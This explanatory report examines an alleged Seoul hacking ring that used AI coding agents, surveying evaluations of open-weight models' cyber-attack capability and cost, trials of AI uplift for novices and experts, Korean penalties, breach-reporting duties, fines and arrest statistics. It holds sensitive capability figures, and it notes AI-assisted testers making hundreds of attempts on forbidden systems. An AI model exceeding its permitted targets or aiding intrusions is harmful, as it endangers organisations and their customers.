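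AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's measurements, puts the gap at six to seven months as of 16 October. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened again. But AISI warned that its estimate might not hold after closed models made a large jump in April.

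GLM-5.3, which the bank attacker had used with Claude Code, was the leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's October comparison. Epoch AI also found that the model could produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Attacks on most golf clubs would not need to be this sophisticated.

The open-weight models still fell well short of the best American models on The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. That may be enough for a criminal with many possible victims, who loses little when an attack fails and can move on to another company.

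A failed attempt can cost very little. AISI estimated that a long run on The Last Ones cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. Opus 4.6 was one of the models Sperisen and colleagues used to solve RAND's tasks in under an hour. In the Seoul case, A could therefore have had a free model of about that standard more than two months before police say he started using AI. If a gap of six or seven months persists, open-weight models will reach the level needed for Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027.

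### Whether beginners or experts gain more

RAND's trial suggests that AI helps novices more than technical participants. On the easiest attack, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Novices who finished a task were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence because the differences could be due to chance. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the chatbots mainly helped them get started and keep going.

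A large hacking contest produced the opposite pattern. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports results from 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents, that tackled 36 challenges over three days. The AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall. Among elite teams the figure was 4.1, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes.

Teams in a contest choose their own methods, so the elite teams that used AI may have been stronger to begin with. The organiser, Hack The Box, sells cybersecurity training, and its briefing recommends investing in people who can direct AI agents. The briefing also gives a different number of teams, 1,493. Still, a fourfold gain for experts is close to what Yu and colleagues found in a controlled trial.

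Task difficulty could explain much of the disagreement. A trained person can often finish an easy task alone, so AI adds little, while a beginner may need the help to finish. On a hard task where the agent still makes poor choices, a beginner may not notice them, so the trained person gains more. As models improve, agents can finish more of the hard tasks regardless of the user's skill.

What A learned at the security company probably mattered if his unnamed model was like the one in Yu and colleagues' trial, where much of the success came from people who knew when to redirect the agent. If the model was closer to those in RAND's retest, and the websites were badly defended, he might have needed much less of that knowledge.

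These tests give good support to the police's claim that AI lets one person attack far more organisations, at least for a trained person, although none of them shows a gain as large as A's. RAND's retest is better evidence than A's own record for the claim that AI lets untrained people carry out such attacks. The evidence lacks a trial that gives real novices a 2026 coding agent and a realistic target.

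### What the tests leave out

None of these tests had defenders trying to throw the attacker out. AISI's practice networks impose no penalty for setting off alarms. The university's IT staff knew about Lin and colleagues' test and watched for problems, but they weren't trying to fight off an intruder. Sperisen and colleagues want tests with active defenders, who may also have AI. This gap in the evidence is serious for a bank but matters less for a private academy where nobody watches the logs at night, and many of the Seoul ring's alleged victims probably had no such monitoring either.

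Participants also had no reason to hide. A real intruder who fears arrest has to disguise where the connection comes from, avoid leaving traces and sometimes abandon a promising target. The tests do not count the time this takes. Hiding also takes control, which AI users in Yu and colleagues' trial often lacked. They made 505 attempts on forbidden systems, while the testers without AI made 8. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but such attempts were common among the other AI users too. A criminal has no list of permitted targets, but every unplanned connection leaves another log entry, and detectives traced A partly through such logs.

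A trial with fixed hours and a single target can understate how much AI helps a thief. Participants in Yu and colleagues' trial stopped after eight hours, while A could have left his tools running overnight against several companies at once. This difference could explain much of the gap between the fourfold gain in the trial and his 16-fold rise. A trial that gave each participant a week and a hundred small networks could test this.

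The researchers also chose the targets, and the tests ended with the break-in. None of the tests measured whether AI helps a criminal choose victims or get them to pay.

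## Korean law, unreported breaches and arrest figures

Police accuse A, the alleged ringleader, of breaching the Network Act and of extortion and attempted extortion. Those offences depend on what a defendant did to the victims, whatever tools he used, so a court that tries A will not have to decide how much AI helped him.

### The offences and their maximum penalties

| Offence | Law | Maximum penalty |
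|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into a network, or an attempt at it | Network Act, article 71 | 5 years in prison or a fine of 50 million won ($38,000) |
| Stealing or disclosing other people's secrets | Network Act, article 71 | The same |
| Extortion, or an attempt at it | Criminal Act, articles 350 and 352 | 10 years or 20 million won ($15,000) |
| Habitual extortion | Criminal Act, article 351 | Up to half as much again |

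The Network Act penalties come from 법제처's *Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection* (2024), the legislation ministry's English version of the text in force from July 2024. The law firm Daeryun quotes the Criminal Act articles. Police have not said which Network Act articles they applied. Intrusion is the obvious offence, but copying customer files might also count as stealing secrets.

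Extortion carries a maximum prison term of 10 years, twice the maximum for intrusion, though the ring's known income from extortion was only 300,000 won. When a Korean court sentences a person for several offences at once, it generally takes the longest maximum and can raise it by half. A would therefore face at most 15 years for ordinary extortion and intrusion, whether the conviction covered 15 organisations or 90.

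The actual sentence is likely to be much lower. The Sentencing Commission's *Chapter 22 Crimes of Extortion* sorts cases by the offender's profit, and its first category covers anything below 30 million won, which is a hundred times what the ring is known to have made. The guidelines also cover a separate offence of extortion by several people, which might fit the accomplices who allegedly telephoned victims, but police have announced only extortion.

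None of the Network Act's penalty articles mentions AI. A judge could still consider its use, because Korean courts take into account the means and results of a crime when choosing a sentence within the legal range. Breaking into 60 organisations in six weeks would count against A even if he had done it without AI.

None of the bills before a National Assembly subcommittee in April 2026 would have created an offence of AI-assisted intrusion or added to the sentence for it. Shin & Kim's *｢정보통신망 이용촉진 및 정보보호 등에 관한 법률」 주요 개정 동향 및 시사점* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes proposals to make companies at fault for a breach pay for the official investigation, and to let courts award damages of up to three times the loss. Others concern internet-connected devices and cloud systems. One would protect security researchers who look for weaknesses under a company's published rules, which would make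 it clearer when a break-in attempt has the owner's permission.

The science ministry has since announced plans for tougher punishment for hackers and for companies that destroy evidence of a breach. It told the National Assembly in November that it would seek to amend the Network Act from 2027, according to 서 (2026) in *사이버 침해사고 31% 급증…"AI로 대규모 사이버 공격 가능*. The ministry's document is about hacking in the age of AI, but the heavier penalties would apply to hackers in general. They would not apply to A, since Korean courts cannot impose a heavier penalty retroactively.

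A special penalty for using AI would also be hard to apply, because prosecutors would have to prove which break-ins involved AI. So far, police have said only that they believe about 60 did.

### Adding the other 75 organisations to the case

The first file that police sent to prosecutors covers only the 15 reported thefts, probably because of the ten-day limit on holding A. Those thefts account for about 11% of the alleged records. 최 reports that police intend to investigate the remaining 75 or so thefts.

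Police can investigate intrusions without a complaint from each victim. The Network Act bars prosecutors from pursuing some offences, such as online defamation, against the victim's wishes, but it sets no such condition for intrusion. Police still need evidence, much of which is on the victims' own servers.

For each intrusion charge, prosecutors must show that A entered a particular system without the owner's permission. A stolen customer list on his computer would help, if investigators can tell which company it came from. An extortion charge also requires proof that he or an accomplice threatened the organisation and demanded something. About 52 of the 90 organisations received no demand, so the charges involving them would probably cover only intrusion and data theft.

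Korean law does not allow a conviction based on a confession alone, so A's own statements cannot make up for every gap in the evidence. This could make the oldest cases harder to prove. If a victim has deleted its server logs from the autumn of 2025, the stolen file may be the only other evidence of the break-in.

Prosecutors can prove all of this without mentioning AI. The courts may therefore never closely examine the police figure of about 60 AI-assisted break-ins, unless prosecutors use it to argue for a longer sentence.

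### Whom a breached organisation must tell

Korean organisations owe their breach reports to regulators, not to the police. Two laws apply, with different deadlines:

| Law | Whom to tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| Network Act | The science ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) | Within 24 hours of learning of an intrusion |
| Personal Information Protection Act | The Personal Information Protection Commission, which is the privacy regulator, or KISA | Within 72 hours of learning of a leak that meets the reporting criteria |
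| Personal Information Protection Act | The people whose data leaked | Since 11 September 2026, as soon as a leak seems possible |

The 24-hour rule applies to providers of online services. The act's definition includes anyone who provides information commercially over a telecoms network, so a golf club that takes bookings on its website probably counts. In 2023 the act still required a report "immediately", and Shin & Kim's *정보통신서비스 제공자의 침해사고 신고기간을 명시한 정보통신망법 개정안 발의* (2023) noted that there was no court ruling or official guidance on what that meant.

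The notice a company sends to the people affected must explain how they can limit the damage and whom to contact. Since the amendment that the National Assembly passed in February 2026, it must also explain how to claim compensation from the company, according to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the firm Lee & Ko (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

Under the amendment, a company can also no longer wait until it has confirmed a leak before telling its customers. A threatening email with a genuine sample of customer data surely makes a leak seem possible, so a club that obeys the law has to tell its members then. That leaves the extortionist with much less leverage. About three quarters of A's 44 days with the AI tools fell on or after 11 September, so if he spread the 60 break-ins evenly, about 45 would have come under the new rule.

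### The fines since September 2026

The amended privacy law raised the maximum fine from 3% to 10% of a company's total revenue. It took effect on 11 September (박, 2026, *개인정보 유출 제재 강화에도 해킹범죄 검거 저조…대응 역량 과제*). Changes to the Network Act followed on 1 October (law firm Hwawoo, 2026, *기타정책동향*).

| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Ordinary violation of the privacy law | 3% of total revenue, leaving out revenue unrelated to the violation |
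| Serious violation of the privacy law, from 11 September 2026 | 10% of total revenue |
| Two or more intrusions within five years through intent or gross negligence, from 1 October 2026 | 3% of revenue |
| Failure to report an intrusion, in the 2024 text of the Network Act | 10 million won ($7,600) |

The 10% fine is for exceptional cases. Ko and colleagues list repeated violations within three years and harm to at least 10 million people, when either results from intent or gross negligence. The ring's alleged victims lost about 8.2 million records in total, so no single company could have reached the 10 million threshold through this theft. A company with earlier violations could still face the 10% fine.

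Even the ordinary maximum fine is frightening for a small business. A golf club with yearly revenue of 10 billion won could be fined up to 300 million won, more than 30 times the ring's average demand of about 9.5 million won. Arguing that most of its revenue had nothing to do with the leak is unlikely to lower that maximum much, because the exception for unrelated revenue has been narrow in practice, as Ko and colleagues explain. But a hacked company is not fined automatically. The regulator first examines whether the company neglected its security duties, and the fine can be well below the maximum.

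The 2024 text of the Network Act set a much smaller maximum penalty for hiding an intrusion, roughly equal to the ring's average demand. The privacy law has its own penalty for unreported leaks, and the 2026 amendments may have changed these amounts. Still, a manager who thinks only about money might prefer a small risk of being fined for silence to a larger fine for poor security. Silence has been riskier since 1 October, when the government gained the power to open an investigation on suspicion alone. A company caught hiding an intrusion could face both fines.

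### Why 75 organisations had not reported

When police announced the case, about 75 of the 90 organisations had not reported a theft. Many of them may have been unaware of it rather than concealing it.

The ring made demands on 38 organisations. Of the 75 organisations that did not report, between 37 and 52, or roughly half to two thirds, had received no demand to alert them. The lower figure assumes that none of the 15 organisations that reported had received a demand, and the higher figure assumes that all 15 had. 권 (2026) reports in *금융권부터 공공기관까지 줄줄이 뚫렸다…왜 못 막나* that some Korean organisations have taken more than a year to notice a breach. The reporting deadlines start only when an organisation learns of the intrusion or leak, so those that did not know had broken no reporting rule.

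Some of the others may have told a regulator but not the police, so the police count does not show how many organisations met their legal duties. The regulators have not published a matching figure for the 90.

At most 15 of the 38 threatened organisations (39%) reported a theft to police. Some of the others may have thought the email was a bluff, since fake threats are common. Some may have paid quietly, and others may have feared the fines.

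### Heavy fines and the threat of exposure

The government argues that heavy fines make neglect expensive. In May 2026, Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the privacy regulator, presented the new maximum fine as part of a shift towards preventing leaks, and the plan also included incentives for companies, according to The Financial News' *Government to Introduce Fines of Up to 10% of Sales* (2026). If a company with revenue of 10 billion won sees a 2% chance each year of the maximum fine, its expected cost is 6 million won a year when the maximum is 3% of revenue and 20 million won when it is 10%, so the higher maximum would justify spending more than three times as much to avoid the fine.

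There is little evidence that Korean companies respond this way. 권 writes that fines had reached a record high while spending on security and specialist staff had barely changed. This mostly reflects the old maximum fine, since the new one had been in force for less than seven weeks when the article appeared. Smaller businesses may not have known about either maximum.

The argument against heavy fines is that extortionists can use them as a threat, as police say this ring did. At least 23 threatened organisations stayed silent, which is consistent with the threat having worked. But only one organisation is known to have paid, so any fear of fines rarely made the ring money.

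The 10% maximum fine can't explain much of the failure to report in this case. The thefts began a year before it took effect, and by the end of September police had caught most of the accomplices who pressured the victims. Police files could provide a better test. If organisations that received a demand after 11 September were less likely to report it than those threatened earlier, that would suggest the higher fines discouraged reporting, though the later victims would also have had less time to come forward.

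National figures suggest that record fines have not stopped companies from reporting leaks. The privacy regulator received 499 leak reports in the first seven months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 헤럴드경제's *또 해킹이야?”…개인정보 유출 신고, 7개월 만에 지난해 기록 넘었다* (2026). However, leaks may have risen even faster than reports, and there is no official figure for unreported leaks.

Companies may also stay silent because reporting may not bring much help. In a December article for the news site iNews24, 최효경 describes a company that reported a hack in September as soon as it found out, and had heard nothing back by December. KISA told her that analysing the cause and giving technical support takes one to four months on average. From 2022 to 2025, reported intrusions more than doubled, while KISA's specialist staff grew only from 25 to 37, raising the caseload from about 46 per person to 64. Hwang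 Seok-jin of Dongguk University pointed out to her that companies have a deadline for reporting but the government has no clear deadline for its first response.

Both arguments about fines could be right, because a large fine gives companies a reason to protect data before a theft and a reason to hide the theft afterwards. A lower fine for companies that report quickly would weaken the incentive to hide a theft while keeping some of the incentive to protect data. Faster help would do the same.

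### Reported intrusions and arrests

Police statistics show that most people who break into Korean networks are not caught. Asia Business Daily's *An Average of 13 Crimes Occur Daily* (2024) gives the yearly figures for network intrusion crimes:

| Period | Cases | Share in which police caught a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,638 | 27.6% |
| 2020 | 4,344 | 20.9% |
| 2021 | 3,845 | 32.6% |
| 2022 | 3,494 | 20.8% |
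| 2023 | 4,223 | 28.0% |
| First half of 2024 | 2,381 | 21.4% |

The share moved up and down without a clear trend. 서울신문 reports that police solved 22.8% of about 3,500 hacking cases a year from 2020 to 2025, leaving some 2,700 unsolved annually. The newspaper cites the difficulty of tracing foreign network addresses and the need for international cooperation. The Network Act covers acts committed abroad that affect Korean users, but this is of little use if police cannot identify the offenders.

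One large case can affect these figures. If police recorded each of the ring's 90 break-ins as a separate solved case, the share for a typical year would rise by about two percentage points, even though they had caught only one alleged hacker.

The regulators' figures count reports from organisations, and they have risen quickly:

| Period | Intrusions reported to the science ministry and KISA | Leaks reported to the privacy regulator |
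|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,142 | 167 |
| 2023 | – | 318 |
| 2024 | 1,887 | – |
| 2025 | 2,383 | 447 |
| First half of 2026 | 1,236 | 432 |
| January to August 2026 | 1,830 | 579 |
| January to October 2026 | 2,587 | – |

Most of these numbers come from 최효경, 권 and 서, and the intrusion figure for 2024 is from Digital Today (2026). Hacking caused 61.7% of the leaks reported in 2025, and staff mistakes caused 24.6%.

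There were 429 intrusion reports in October 2026, compared with an average of 229 a month from January to August. The attacks on the banks may have led other companies to check their systems, and October was also the first month under the tougher Network Act. Rule changes can greatly affect such numbers. In 2024, leak reports from public bodies more than doubled, which Asia Business Daily's *Half of Last Year's Personal Data Breaches Were Due to Hacking* (2025) attributes to stricter reporting standards.

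A lot of stolen data also appears to go unreported. Organisations reported losing about 40.4 million records from January to July 2026, according to 헤럴드경제. One breach at the streaming service Tving in May exposed about 39.5 million accounts. If the total includes all of those, the other leaks reported in those months total only about 900,000 records. The Seoul ring alone allegedly took nine times as many over thirteen months, mostly from organisations that had not reported a theft to police. Companies may also underestimate their losses when they first report them.

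### No official count of AI use

None of these statistics records whether an attacker used AI. The police figures for 2024 divide network intrusion crimes into hacking, malicious programs, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system with traffic) and others. The privacy regulator's categories for the cause of a leak include hacking, staff mistakes and system errors. Both sets of categories would count a break-in as hacking whether the attacker used ARTEX or worked by hand.

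No one can therefore tell from official figures how much of the rise in 2026 is due to AI. 서 reports that the science ministry could only "presume" that the hacker behind the attacks on 16 financial firms had used AI tools for large-scale automated attacks. The rise began well before ARTEX appeared in July 2026. Private companies reported 47 leaks caused by hacking in 2022 and 232 in 2025, according to 권. Older AI tools, better detection, stricter rules and more hackers may each have contributed to that increase.

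The missing figures also make it hard to check whether the Seoul arrests were really the country's first of their kind.

Adding a checkbox for AI use to the crime statistics would help only a little, because the count would mostly cover hackers who were caught. It would be more useful to record AI use as confirmed, suspected or unknown, along with the number of break-ins before and after the suspect began using AI.
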